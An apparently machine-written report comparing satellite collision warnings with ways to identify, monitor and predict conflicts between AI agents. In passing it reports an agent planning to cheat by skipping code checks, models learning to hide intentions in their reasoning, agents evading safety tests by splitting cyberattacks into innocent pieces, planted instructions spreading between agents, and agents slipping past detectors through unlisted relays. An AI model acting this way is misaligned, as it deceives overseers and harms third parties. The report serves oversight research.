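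Memory makes it harder to say what counts as one agent. An agent that runs for months and rewrites its own notes has one user and one history, so it remains one instance, but its behavior may eventually change as much as if the model had been fine-tuned. In a footnote, Chan and colleagues suggest that an identifier might one day refer to an instance only during a specific period. This would help an investigator who wants to know what state the agent was in when it caused harm, but it would be less useful to someone sending a warning, who needs an address that still works.

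Ancestor links are meant to connect sub-agents to the agent that started them. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several others, possibly with different deployers, and tells each one to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each calling agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably do this without IDs, by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly. If any deployer along the way drops a link, the police can't use the IDs to trace the calls back past that point.

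The company running a misbehaving sub-agent may be able to stop it within seconds, but the parent agent may start another if it still has its instructions, so a warning would need to go to the operators of both. Deciding where to send a warning is also difficult when one company builds a product on another's model and serves it to a third. Chan and colleagues say that the company in the middle should pass the model supplier's ID along to the end user.

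The most serious difficulty is an agent that someone runs at home. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run an agent without a deployer to issue an ID. They could also write a program that combines sessions from two AI companies without either company knowing. Chan and colleagues leave the details to later work, but they suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, so that people who run their own agents can still use services that ask for an ID. This would help owners who want an ID, but others could still go without one, and there is no equivalent of satellite-tracking radar to detect their agents.

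### What the current schemes prove

The most detailed of the new schemes is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which builds on the system of domain names. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe how an operator registers an agent:

1. The operator submits a domain name, a version number, at least one address at which the agent can be reached, and a request for a certificate.
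2. A registration authority checks that the operator controls the domain, by asking it to place a given value in the domain's records or on its website.
3. The authority issues an identity certificate for that version of the agent at that domain. A separate, ordinary web certificate protects the connection.
4. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can read and that its keeper can only add to.

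The log relies on hashes, short strings that software computes from data and that change if the data change. Software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash represents the whole log. The log's keeper signs that final hash. To check that an entry is in a log of n entries, a client needs only about log₂ n other hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. If the keeper later alters an entry, the final hash no longer matches the signed one. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that this protection fails if the registration authority and the log's keeper collude, and propose also publishing the final hashes on an independent ledger.

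A client can check only the ordinary web certificate, also compare it with a fingerprint in the domain's records, or do both and check the log. The draft calls these levels bronze, silver and gold. They describe how thoroughly the client checked and do not rate the agent.

Courtney and colleagues motivate the scheme with the example of a payment agent that has to send 50,000 dollars to a supplier and meets an impostor at a look-alike domain. Basic registration does not fully solve this problem, because the impostor controls the look-alike domain and could register it. Protection comes from optional additions such as a legal entity identifier, an international code for a particular organisation. A payment agent that required the right code would have much better grounds for trust.

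The other example is a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS requires a new version number and a new certificate after every change to the software. But the certificate records what the operator declared, so an operator who doesn't report a change keeps a valid certificate. Monitoring services compare the agent's public records with the log but don't inspect the running code. The draft leaves such checks to future work.

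ANS names a version of a service, so all the sessions running on that version have the same name. The draft's performance target for a registration authority, 1,000 registrations an hour, would be enough for software releases but too low for chat sessions. A warning sent using ANS could therefore reach the company behind the domain, but the company would need something like the instance identifier in *IDs for AI Systems* to find the session responsible, so the two schemes could be used together.

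Agent Name Service (ANS) became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, reports that eleven organisations support the project and that its specification now consists of seven documents. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the documents as drafts and says that applications must still decide what an agent may do.

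China has gone further towards a compulsory system. In June 2026 its standards administration released seven documents on connecting agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a code and issues credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. Each code belongs to only one agent, but the ministry's explanation leaves open whether a copy used by someone else counts as a separate agent.

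The documents are guidance for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that the administration intends to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. Every agent operating in China might then need one. In November 2026, organisers of a forum at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen launched a platform for registering agents and looking up their identities across systems, according to *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026) in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报).

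The IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has not adopted a general identity scheme for agents. The ANS draft appeared on its website as an independent submission, which is not an IETF standard, and was set to expire on 15 October 2026. The IETF's working groups have concentrated on parts that agents could share with other software. One group, WIMSE, works on identity for "workloads", or running programs, so that one program can prove to another which organisation's system issued its identity. A workload identity comes closer than a domain name to identifying a single instance, but it works between companies only if each trusts the other's system to issue identities.

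A 2020 IETF standard for exchanging access tokens covers delegation. A token can record, in nested layers, that one program is acting for another, which was acting for a person. The same format could record a chain of sub-agents. Under the standard, services must base access decisions on the current actor and the party it acts for, and treat earlier actors as information only, so the chain would mainly help someone trace an action afterwards.

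| Scheme | What gets an identifier | Who vouches for it | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IDs for AI Systems* (proposal) | One instance | The deployer | This deployer issued this ID for this output |
| Agent Name Service (draft) | A version of an agent at a domain | A registration authority | The registrant controlled the domain and declared this version |
| China's GB/Z 185 (guidance) | One agent | A registration provider | The provider verified the agent and its registration is valid |
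| IETF workload identity (in development) | A running program | The organisation that runs it | That organisation's system issued the program's credentials |

Figures on adoption are scarce. 中国网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report on a Chinese state news site, puts the first batch of Chinese identity codes at just over 2,000 in July. 央视财经's *今年活跃智能体已达495万个！我国工业互联网体系化发展领跑全球* (2026), from the finance service of China's state broadcaster, gives 4.95 million active agents in the country in 2026. That would be about one code for every 2,500 agents, but the ratio is rough because providers may have issued many more codes after July and the two reports may count agents differently. For ANS, the Linux Foundation gives no number of registered agents, but points to other directories and tools that can check ANS identities.

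### Finding an agent and finding someone answerable

Many agent registries are directories that help a customer's software find an agent that can do a job. One example is DNS-AID, another Linux Foundation project. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* explains that a client can look up an agent by name, search for a capability, or browse the agents at a domain. According to Courtney and colleagues, a client uses DNS-AID to learn where to connect and ANS to learn whether to trust what it finds there.

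People whose agents offer a service have good reason to list them in such a directory. A warning system would also need to cover agents that offer no service, such as a private assistant that only visits other people's websites. That assistant may have no public address to list, but ANS requires at least one.

A register meant to hold someone accountable has to cover owners who would rather not register, so its supporters usually rely on the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that some system authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to send it. It proposes an independent register in which every AI system is a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. Organisations would then have grounds to admit only registered agents.

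Other legal scholars have looked for lighter arrangements. Kevin Werbach has proposed tiered registration, so that not every agent would face the same requirements. Noam Kolt, who also worked on *IDs for AI Systems*, argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the law should aim for inclusivity, visibility and liability, and he treats identifiers as one tool for visibility. On this view, identifiers provide evidence that courts and legislators can use, but they still have to decide who pays.

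Tiers seem more workable because the hard cases differ so much. A bank that lets agents move large sums can refuse any agent without a verified owner, and has strong reasons to. A public forum that did the same would exclude many harmless users to stop a few bad ones, and would collect information about people's activities that it has little need for. With tiers, however, the least demanding places will remain open to agents that nobody can trace.

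Sending a warning requires less information than assigning liability. To warn of a collision, the Space Force needs only a working address for someone who can move the satellite, whereas lawyers may spend years afterward establishing which state was the launching state and whether it was at fault. An agent's identifier could likewise be useful if it led reliably to a staffed contact at the operator, even if the law had not settled who would pay for the damage. For agents that companies run for their customers, the existing proposals could supply such a contact if the companies kept it up to date. For an agent on a private computer, the website it is using may be the only party that can act, by slowing the agent down or blocking it.

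## What outsiders can observe and what operators must disclose

People can use an identifier to find out whom to contact about an agent, but someone first has to notice that the agent is doing something worth a warning. For satellites, the information needed for a warning comes partly from sensors and partly from the satellites' owners.

### What sensors miss in orbit

Outsiders can track a satellite by radar or telescope without its owner's permission, but they can't tell by observing it whether it will fire its thrusters in an hour. After an unannounced manoeuvre, predictions based on the catalogue follow the old path until a sensor finds the satellite again.

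According to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), SpaceX said in October 2026 that its Starlink satellites had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites that year, and that only about half of the operators shared flight paths. Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, or roughly 900 a day. The company says that without shared flight paths, tracking systems can lose a satellite for hours or days.

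WFTV doesn't say what distance SpaceX counts as close, so many of these passes may have been harmless. The four-hour window is more worrying than the total because Space Force screenings are about eight hours apart, and a warning that depended on the next screening could arrive after the satellites had passed each other.

SpaceX has an interest in the matter because, as the largest satellite operator, it has the most encounters and gains the most when others share their flight paths. It also did the counting itself, and it has urged the US regulator to demand more openness from other operators, some of which are its competitors. However, SpaceX already does what it asks of others, since it publishes its own flight paths every hour.

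At a congress in Turkey, SpaceX's Michael Nicolls showed a chart of operators that don't share. Sayers (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that Chinese and Russian organisations stood out, but that the chart also included some from the United States, Europe and Japan.

Even operators who share data may do it badly. In a July report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) complains that some stop uploading ephemerides for long periods, and that others upload them only before a planned manoeuvre or after radar has already revealed a risky pass. Some files arrive too late for screening. Others are plainly wrong, such as those that show a satellite in a stable circular orbit on a path back to the ground. Some give covariances so small that the satellite's real position falls outside the stated uncertainty.

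Independent tracking can expose many of these errors, which gives operators who share a reason to be accurate.

### How Stargaze uses cameras already in orbit

Many satellites carry star trackers, small cameras that work out which way the satellite is pointing from the stars in view. Other satellites and pieces of debris sometimes cross the picture. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes how the company turned these crossings into a tracking system:

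1. Nearly 30,000 star trackers on Starlink satellites record passing objects. They make about 30 million detections a day, or roughly 1,000 per camera.
2. Software combines the detections into an estimated orbit for each object. It needs several, because one picture shows the direction of an object but not its distance.
3. The system predicts where each object will go, screens the predictions for close approaches, and issues CDMs. SpaceX says this takes minutes, compared with several hours for the usual screening.

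According to a US government expert cited in Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system*, Stargaze's cameras can monitor only the lower part of low Earth orbit. The system detects manoeuvres only after they have begun, and SpaceX itself calls operators the most definitive source of their satellites' trajectories.

SpaceX tested the screening platform with more than a dozen operators and opened Stargaze to others in August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). The service is free, but operators must submit their own ephemerides to receive conjunction data messages (CDMs), which are based on Stargaze's observations and other participants' ephemerides. Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* says that results usually arrive less than a minute after an operator submits a trajectory,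 and that only satellite operators can connect their software to the platform.

USSPACECOM, the US military's space command, has more open terms. It gives its catalogue and basic orbit data to any registered user, and had more than 180,000 registered users in over 190 countries. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Comes Up With Yet Another New Business Model* likens Stargaze to social media, because operators give their data in exchange for the "free" service. Richard DalBello, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, welcomed Stargaze. But he argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that governments still need a neutral public system that doesn't depend on one operator's platform, incentives or terms.

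### Two close approaches in late 2025

SpaceX uses a near miss from late 2025 to show the value of fast tracking. A satellite whose operator shared no ephemeris was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite, and the calculated probability of collision was zero. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change and sent out new CDMs, and within an hour of the detection the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre.

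A shared ephemeris would have revealed the danger before the other satellite fired its thrusters, when its operator could have chosen a different manoeuvre. Tracking revealed it only afterwards, and slower tracking might have missed it, as SpaceX argues.

The other case followed a Chinese launch. On 12 December 2025, one of nine newly launched satellites passed about 200 metres from Starlink 6079 at an altitude of 560 kilometres. Nicolls complained publicly that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated with the operators of satellites already in orbit.

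*Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* (Wall, 2025) quotes the reply from CAS Space, which launched the rocket. The company said it always uses ground-based tracking to choose a launch window that avoids known objects. It added that the close approach happened nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, long after the launch mission had ended. It offered to help and called for the two countries' commercial space industries to work together again.

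Jonathan's Space Report (2026), Jonathan McDowell's newsletter, supports part of each account. McDowell confirms that launch-risk predictions don't usually extend to two days after launch. He also reports that US tracking data arrived too late for SpaceX to move its satellite, even though the Space Force published orbits for this launch faster than for similar ones. He concludes that all operators, including Chinese ones, should publish their ephemerides.

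The satellite was in a known gap between the end of launch screening and the military's cataloguing of new satellites. SpaceX says this gap lasts from one day to several weeks. During that time, the operator may be the only party that knows the satellite's path accurately. SpaceX releases its satellites at about 300 kilometres, where few others fly, and arranges temporary catalogue numbers so that it can submit ephemerides within hours. It says many other operators don't make such arrangements.

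The two cases were very probably separate events. In the 60-metre case, a satellite on a known path changed course and the Starlink satellite got out of the way. After the Chinese launch, the tracking data came too late for the Starlink satellite to react. The cases are easy to confuse because Breaking Defense describes the December scare as an unannounced manoeuvre by a Chinese satellite, which sounds more like the 60-metre case, and SpaceX's account of that case gives neither the date nor the other satellite's name.

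### Who sees what an agent does

Sensors can track a satellite's position from a distance, but an agent has no equivalent property for them to measure. It leaves traces with the companies that handle its messages, though each company sees a different part of its activity.

Suppose a shop runs an agent to restock its shelves. The agent's software runs on a rented server and calls an AI company's model. The agent compares prices on several suppliers' websites, places an order and pays by card.

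| Observer | What it can normally see | What it normally misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | The instructions, the tool calls and their results | What other operators' agents are doing |
| The model provider | The text sent to the model and its replies, including requests to use tools | Whether the software carried out those requests, unless it reports back |
| The website or tool | Every request the agent sends to it, and the effect there | The agent's goal and its activity elsewhere |
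| The payment network | The payer, the payee, the amount and the time | The reason for the payment, and anything the agent does without paying |
| The cloud host | The customer's account and its use of computing power | The agent's purpose, unless the host inspects the customer's data |

The operator and the model provider can see the most, but they may choose not to look. Chan and colleagues found that some providers offered business customers a service described as keeping no logs of inputs or outputs. For practical reasons, some of these services did keep logs but deleted them quickly. Google kept them for 72 hours.

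A model provider may also not know whose agent it is serving. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes services that resell hundreds of models through one connection, and relays that pass on a provider's service under an unrelated web address. Many agent tools let a user switch between these routes by changing one setting.

Chan and colleagues also consider decentralised deployments, in which users run agents themselves. Someone who runs a downloadable model on a home computer needs no model provider or cloud host, leaving only the websites and the payment network among the five observers.

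If the user rents computing power, the cloud host could notice a large deployment by its heavy resource use. Businesses normally rent, so hosts could detect companies that run thousands of agents, but they would probably miss someone running only one.

### What operators can monitor and what they should keep

A company can monitor an agent without keeping records of its activity. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging service that deletes abusive messages as they arrive but stores no chats. Such monitoring would suit businesses that don't want an AI company to hold their confidential data.

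Monitoring software has to decide immediately, so it works best with clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools, a limit on usage or a block on sending out sensitive data. It could also flag agents that gain unusual influence, for example by making very large payments or starting many sub-agents. The deployer could then pause the agent until the user confirms the action, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

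Some behaviour is harmful only in combination. Thousands of agents moving money quickly at the same time could crash a market, even though one agent doing so may cause no trouble. Chan and colleagues suggest that monitors could use identifiers to connect the activity of several agents and look for warning signs, such as prices that move together when sellers' agents collude. But a deployer can normally do this only for agents it runs. If two companies' agents keep undoing each other's changes to shared code, each company's monitoring shows only its own agent making a series of reasonable repairs.

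Activity logs allow a slower, more thorough examination. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs record activity at up to three levels: the whole run, single calls to a model or tool, and messages between agents. Logs can include costs, timings, the agent's permissions and its written reasoning.

Developers can record a deployed agent's activity by building recording into its software, which gives direct access to its internal steps. A tool, gateway or other system that the agent connects to can also record what it exchanges with the agent. Outsiders can use only this second method, which doesn't capture reasoning that never leaves the agent's own system.

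Wang and colleagues also caution that a detailed log may still lack the evidence an investigator needs, and that logs in the same format may not mean the same thing. This would matter to anyone comparing two operators' records after their agents clashed. A CDM avoids much of this difficulty because the standard defines what each number means.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers retain three kinds of information and give them to investigators on request: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used.

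Their proposal traces an incident through a chain of causes. System factors, such as poor training data or instructions, come from how developers built the agent. Contextual factors, such as hostile text on a web page, come from the situation. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. If hostile text makes an agent leak a user's data, the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads is a system factor.

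Different records help explain different parts of what led to an agent's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that normally looks up a person's orders before giving advice. When the order system limits how often the agent can use it, the agent gives generic advice instead. The answers alone would look like poor judgement, but details of the tool would reveal the limit. In another example, one of OpenAI's agents was being tested, and its written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping checks on its code.

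Existing incident databases rarely hold such material because they rely on voluntary or public reports. Even full access to it has limits, since Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide them. Observers can soon detect a satellite that leaves its declared path, but an agent may follow its instructions for a long time while its written reasoning misrepresents why.

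Logs also have to outlast the agents they describe. Chan and colleagues point out that harm may appear only after an agent has stopped, or after its user has started another one with the same memory to continue the work. In the second case, investigators might have to treat the two agents' logs as one history. They might also need the tool provider's log, which can show more about what happened to the tool than the deployer's log can.

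### Looking for agents that nobody declared

Records from operators cover only the agents that operators know about or admit to. Employers already face this problem, because staff install agents without asking the IT department. Canale and Soulis built a program called Agent Detector to find such agents on Windows computers and tested it in November 2026.

Behaviour alone doesn't show that a program is an agent. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so do many ordinary programs, such as the ones developers use to install software. An agent could have a behavioural twin, a program that does exactly the same things but connects to a service that isn't an AI model. A detector that looks only at behaviour would have to flag both programs or neither.

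Agent Detector checks whether a program is connected to an AI service, using a list of 184 entries for such services. If the program is connected to one of them and runs commands, the detector reports a probable agent. It also looks for other traces, such as settings files and installed products.

The test used 12 artificial agents, which connected to real AI services but made no successful model calls, and nine harmless programs, including three behavioural twins. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one laptop and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. The table shows what each method found in most of the runs with ordinary user rights.

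| Detection method | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Look for script-running programs that have a web connection and run commands | 9 | 4 |
| Look for any program that has a web connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behaviour-based methods flagged all three twins, as expected from the argument. On the researchers' own computer, the broader method also flagged a code editor and part of Windows.

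Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and it missed one of those two in every run with administrator rights. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed parts of the same test. With only 12 agents tested, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of agents it detects is 74 to 100 percent.

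The scans also came within seconds of each agent's start, when detection is easiest, whereas in normal use the detector would scan once an hour. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to look up the service's name in a temporary list that Windows keeps, and the name disappears from that list within a few minutes. In a separate experiment, 12 agents stayed connected to such services for six minutes. Only 168 of the 288 scans linked the connection to the right service, and none did after 295 seconds.

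Agents that worked in short bursts were also hard to detect. When the researchers scanned one such agent at 40 random moments, they detected it 15 times. The detector completely missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, one inside a virtual Linux system, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

These results come from a favourable setting, because the employer controls the computer and can install software on it. An operator at another company can do neither. To protect employees' privacy, the detector doesn't read prompts or files, so it can detect an agent but not determine what the agent is trying to do. Its designers don't claim it can find an agent that the computer's administrator is determined to hide.

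Radar can detect a satellite whatever its owner calls it, but an agent can escape a detector that relies on a list of addresses by connecting through one that isn't listed.

### Which observer comes closest to radar

No observer of AI agents has an equivalent of radar that works across the whole internet. Radar can track rival operators' satellites without their consent, and it measures the satellites' motion, which determines whether they will collide.

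Operators and model providers know the most, but they see only their own agents or customers, and others depend on them to share what they know. Their records are therefore more like ephemerides, the orbit data that satellite operators supply, than radar readings, which outsiders can collect themselves. Cloud hosts can recognise a large deployment but would have to look inside their customers' systems to learn what it was doing.

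A payment network comes closer because it handles transactions for many companies and can detect a strange pattern or refuse a payment without the agent's operator declaring anything. This could provide valuable independent evidence about agents that spend money, but it can't help when an agent deletes a file or overwrites a colleague's work.

The website or tool where agents meet is the closest equivalent, though only within its own boundaries. It receives requests from both declared and undeclared agents and can record what they change. In the case of the two agents that keep undoing each other's work, the service hosting the code would have a record of both agents' changes and could detect the loop without knowing who ran either one.

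The host wouldn't need to establish that agents were making the changes. The twin problem prevents anyone from counting or identifying agents by their behaviour, but a simple script that restores the same file all night does as much damage as an agent that does so. For this kind of harm, the host can look at the changes themselves, much as radar operators can follow an object without knowing whether it is a working satellite or debris. The host would still need an identifier or an account to find out whom to warn.

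Problems that spread across several websites are harder to see. Websites could pool the logs they already keep, much as SpaceX built Stargaze from cameras that were already in orbit for another purpose. But SpaceX owns all the Starlink cameras, while the logs belong to many companies with different customers and privacy duties.

An agent also leaves no continuous path linking its requests to different websites. To link them, the sites would have to rely on a shared identifier, which an agent could omit or change to avoid being tracked.

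Even pooled logs would record only what agents had already done. A website could learn of an agent's planned action in advance only from the agent's operator, just as others learn of a satellite's planned manoeuvre from the satellite's operator.

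## Whether harmful interactions between agents can be predicted

Analysts can warn satellite operators of a possible collision because satellites move according to known physical laws. Nobody knows of similar laws for how agents behave, so whether anyone can predict a harmful interaction between them depends heavily on which interactions count as harmful.

### An exact definition of agent conflict

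An agent conflict, meaning a foreseeable interaction that would cause harm neither operator intends, has to meet four conditions:

- There are at least two identifiable agents, run by different operators.
- They share a resource, such as a file or an account, which at least one of them will change and the other will read or change.
- There is a time of meeting, a period in which one agent's change can upset the other's work.
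- Both operators wish to avoid the result.

The conflict is foreseeable if someone could establish all this before the harm occurs, using information they would really have.

Database designers have a precise test for harm that comes from bad timing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. A run with two agents counts as correct if they could have reached the same result by working one after the other, in at least one order. Suppose two agents each add 10 to a counter that stands at 100. If they take turns, the counter ends at 120. If both read 100 before either writes, both write 110, and one addition disappears. Neither order gives 110, so the error comes from the timing rather than from either agent's work.

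With this test, most of the quantities in a collision warning have a rough counterpart.

| Orbital quantity | Nearest counterpart for agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The resources an agent has read and those it will change | Outsiders can't measure it, and it may change at any step |
| Uncertainty | The gaps in what others know about those resources | Nobody has a tested way to put a number on it |
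| Closest approach | The time between one agent's reading of a resource and its last action based on that reading | It may last minutes or hours |
| Object size | The amount of the resource that one change affects, such as a line, a file or an account | Designers choose it |

Lyu and colleagues define an action's footprint as everything the action reads and writes. Outsiders have trouble reconstructing a footprint. Lyu and colleagues cite a system that tried to infer from web traffic what agents had read and missed 74 percent of the reads in a coding test.

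Two agents can interfere with each other over a long period because models are slow compared with the tools they use. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model may spend seconds or minutes working out its next step, while a tool carries it out in milliseconds. Before the model finishes, other agents can change a file several times, and the first agent will still act on the old version.

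An object's size depends on how finely designers divide a resource. If they treat a whole file as one object, two agents that edit different functions in it appear to conflict. Treating each function as an object removes this false conflict but gives the system far more objects to track.

The distance between satellites has no good counterpart for agents. Two satellites can miss each other by 200 metres or by two kilometres, but two agents either use the same file or they don't. The formula for the probability of collision can't be applied to agents, because it treats position as uncertain within a space that analysts can measure.

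### Five cases

The definition fits some well-known kinds of harm much better than others.

| Case | A pair of agents? | A shared resource? | A time of meeting? | A harm both operators wish to avoid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents edit one record | Yes | Yes, the record | Yes, from the first reading to the last change | Usually |
| Trading agents in a crash | No, a whole market | Yes, the market | Only once the selling has begun | Mostly, though some may profit |
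| Pricing agents settle on high prices | Sometimes | Yes, the market | No, it happens gradually | No, customers bear the cost |
| A malicious instruction spreads | A chain of pairs | Yes, a message channel or a tool | Only after someone detects the first case | Yes |
| An agent breaks into a third party's system | Often just an agent and a victim | Not before the break-in | Not one that the victim can foresee | Only if the operator didn't order it |

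The example of the counter is the simplest form, but agents can also conflict without changing the same thing. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live group of servers after a faulty update had put the wrong software into several services. One agent had to find and repair every affected service, and the other had to make a trial copy of one of them. The repairing agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read the faulty version before the repair. Both reported success, but the new copy contained the faulty software and was ready to receive real traffic at the next release. The copy would have had the right software if either agent had finished before the other began.

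Reid and colleagues report that the crash of May 2010 briefly wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the value of US shares, and that automated trading was a contributing factor. In such a crash, many programs respond to the same signal at once, and their combined selling becomes a new signal to sell. Checking the traders two at a time would not reveal this, because no single pair causes it. An observer might notice that the market had become fragile, for instance because many agents ran on the same model. In one evaluation of more than 350 language models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. But knowing that the market is fragile doesn't tell any operator which agent to stop or when. Exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far and don't depend on knowing who will interact with whom.

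Pricing agents can learn to keep prices high just by observing how competitors respond to price cuts. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 percent where two or three competing stations had adopted pricing software. That software did not use language models, but agents based on language models have behaved similarly in simulations. The operators gain from the high prices, so this is not an agent conflict, and a warning would give them no reason to act. The warning would be more useful to a regulator or the marketplace.

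*A spreading instruction.* An attacker can write text that makes an agent misbehave and pass the text on to other agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant hostile instructions in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. Operators can't predict when an attack will start, but once one operator detects an infected agent, records of that agent's contacts show which agents may be infected next. An early alert could still protect most of those agents. Reid and colleagues recommend tagging data with its origin so that investigators can trace an infection to its source. They also warn that an infected agent may reword the instruction before passing it on, in which case a search for the original text would miss it.

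Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that websites serve agents and human users through separate channels. If an infection were spreading, a website could then close the agents' channel without affecting human users. Closing it would do little about agents that used the human channel.

An agent that breaks into a company's computers has no prior dealings with the company, and the company can't know when it will arrive. If the operator ordered the break-in, the harm is intended and falls outside the definition. If the agent broke in unprompted while pursuing another task, both parties would want to prevent it, but only the agent's operator has much chance of noticing in time. Even the operator may see little. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz cite research in which agents that had passed safety tests carried out cyberattacks by splitting the work into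 innocent-looking pieces. Ordinary computer security seems a better model for this case than satellite warnings.

### Three settings in the Australian study

Whether anyone can foresee a failure also depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues' study for the Australian government sorts deployments into three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents under no common authority. The failures possible in one setting are also possible in those listed after it.

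| Setting | Interaction failures | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Misunderstandings between agents; errors that pass from one to the next; agreement on a wrong answer; gradual drift away from the facts; leaks of one user's data to another | How to test groups of agents; how to assess the risk of general-purpose agents; how to keep their reasoning readable; how to share data on failures |
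| Federated governance | Words with different meanings in different organisations; spreading malicious instructions; deceptive bargaining; overuse of a shared resource; collusion; agents lured outside the agreed environment; destabilising reactions in unison | Incompatible standards from different vendors; the lack of shared places to test several organisations' agents together |
| Open environments | Mistakes that look like attacks; infection through shared tools; collusion through shared infrastructure; abilities or goals that only a group has; one agent posing as many; a few agents gaining control of shared infrastructure | Who issues identities; how to build reputations that are hard to fake; how to halt or undo a failure across platforms; how to detect groups that gain too much power; how to keep agents' communication readable |

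A warning system between operators would fit best in the federated setting. An organisation that runs all the agents can stop them without one, and operators in an open environment have no agreements with each other, even about whom to notify.

Many of the listed failures are hard to express as a dated warning. In an experiment called GovSim, language models managed shared resources such as a fishery and a pasture. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. This was bad for every agent, but there was no particular pair of agents or moment to warn about, so quotas suit this problem better than alerts.

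Other failures start with one small event whose consequences are very hard to predict. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, spending more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Someone who saw the file appear could have flagged it as odd, but would have had little chance of predicting the search that followed.

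Conflicts are also harder to tell from attacks in open environments. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents tried to identify hidden opponents in their group. The deceivers won 70 percent of the games, though the game would have been roughly even among competent human players. An operator that receives reports from unknown agents has to allow for the possibility that some reports are false.

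### What experiments have measured

The best measurements come from teams of agents and from shared code, where researchers can replay what happened. An audit of more than 200 records of agent teams, cited by Lyu and colleagues, traced more than a third of the failures to poor alignment between agents, including cases where agents worked on the same resource without knowing about each other. These teams usually had one operator, and agents of different operators would presumably know even less about each other.

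Yang and colleagues cite a coding system that scored 63.3 percent on a benchmark when each agent worked in its own copy of the code and the system checked the changes before combining them. Without separate copies, it scored 55.5 percent. A single agent scored 57.2 percent, so in that test adding agents helped only when the system kept them from interfering with each other.

The most realistic figures come from *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026), which covers 33,596 pull requests made by coding agents in 2,807 repositories. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which maintainers can accept or reject. In 79.4 percent of cases, another agent's pull request was open in the same repository at the same time.

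They then took 747 pairs of requests that were open at the same time and tried to combine each pair using Git, the standard version-control software. They could test 716 of the pairs. Git reported a conflict in 19.8 percent of pairs where both requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7 percent of pairs where they came from different products.

The higher clash rate for pairs from different products does not show that rival companies' agents clash twice as often, because the repositories also differed. Nor does the product identify the operator, since two people may both use Codex and one person may use both Codex and Cursor. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares 60 repositories that had both kinds of pair. In those repositories, the clash rate was 28.3 percent for pairs from the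 same product and 43.3 percent for pairs from different products, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Pairs from different products were also rare, making up 0.5 percent of all pairs open together.

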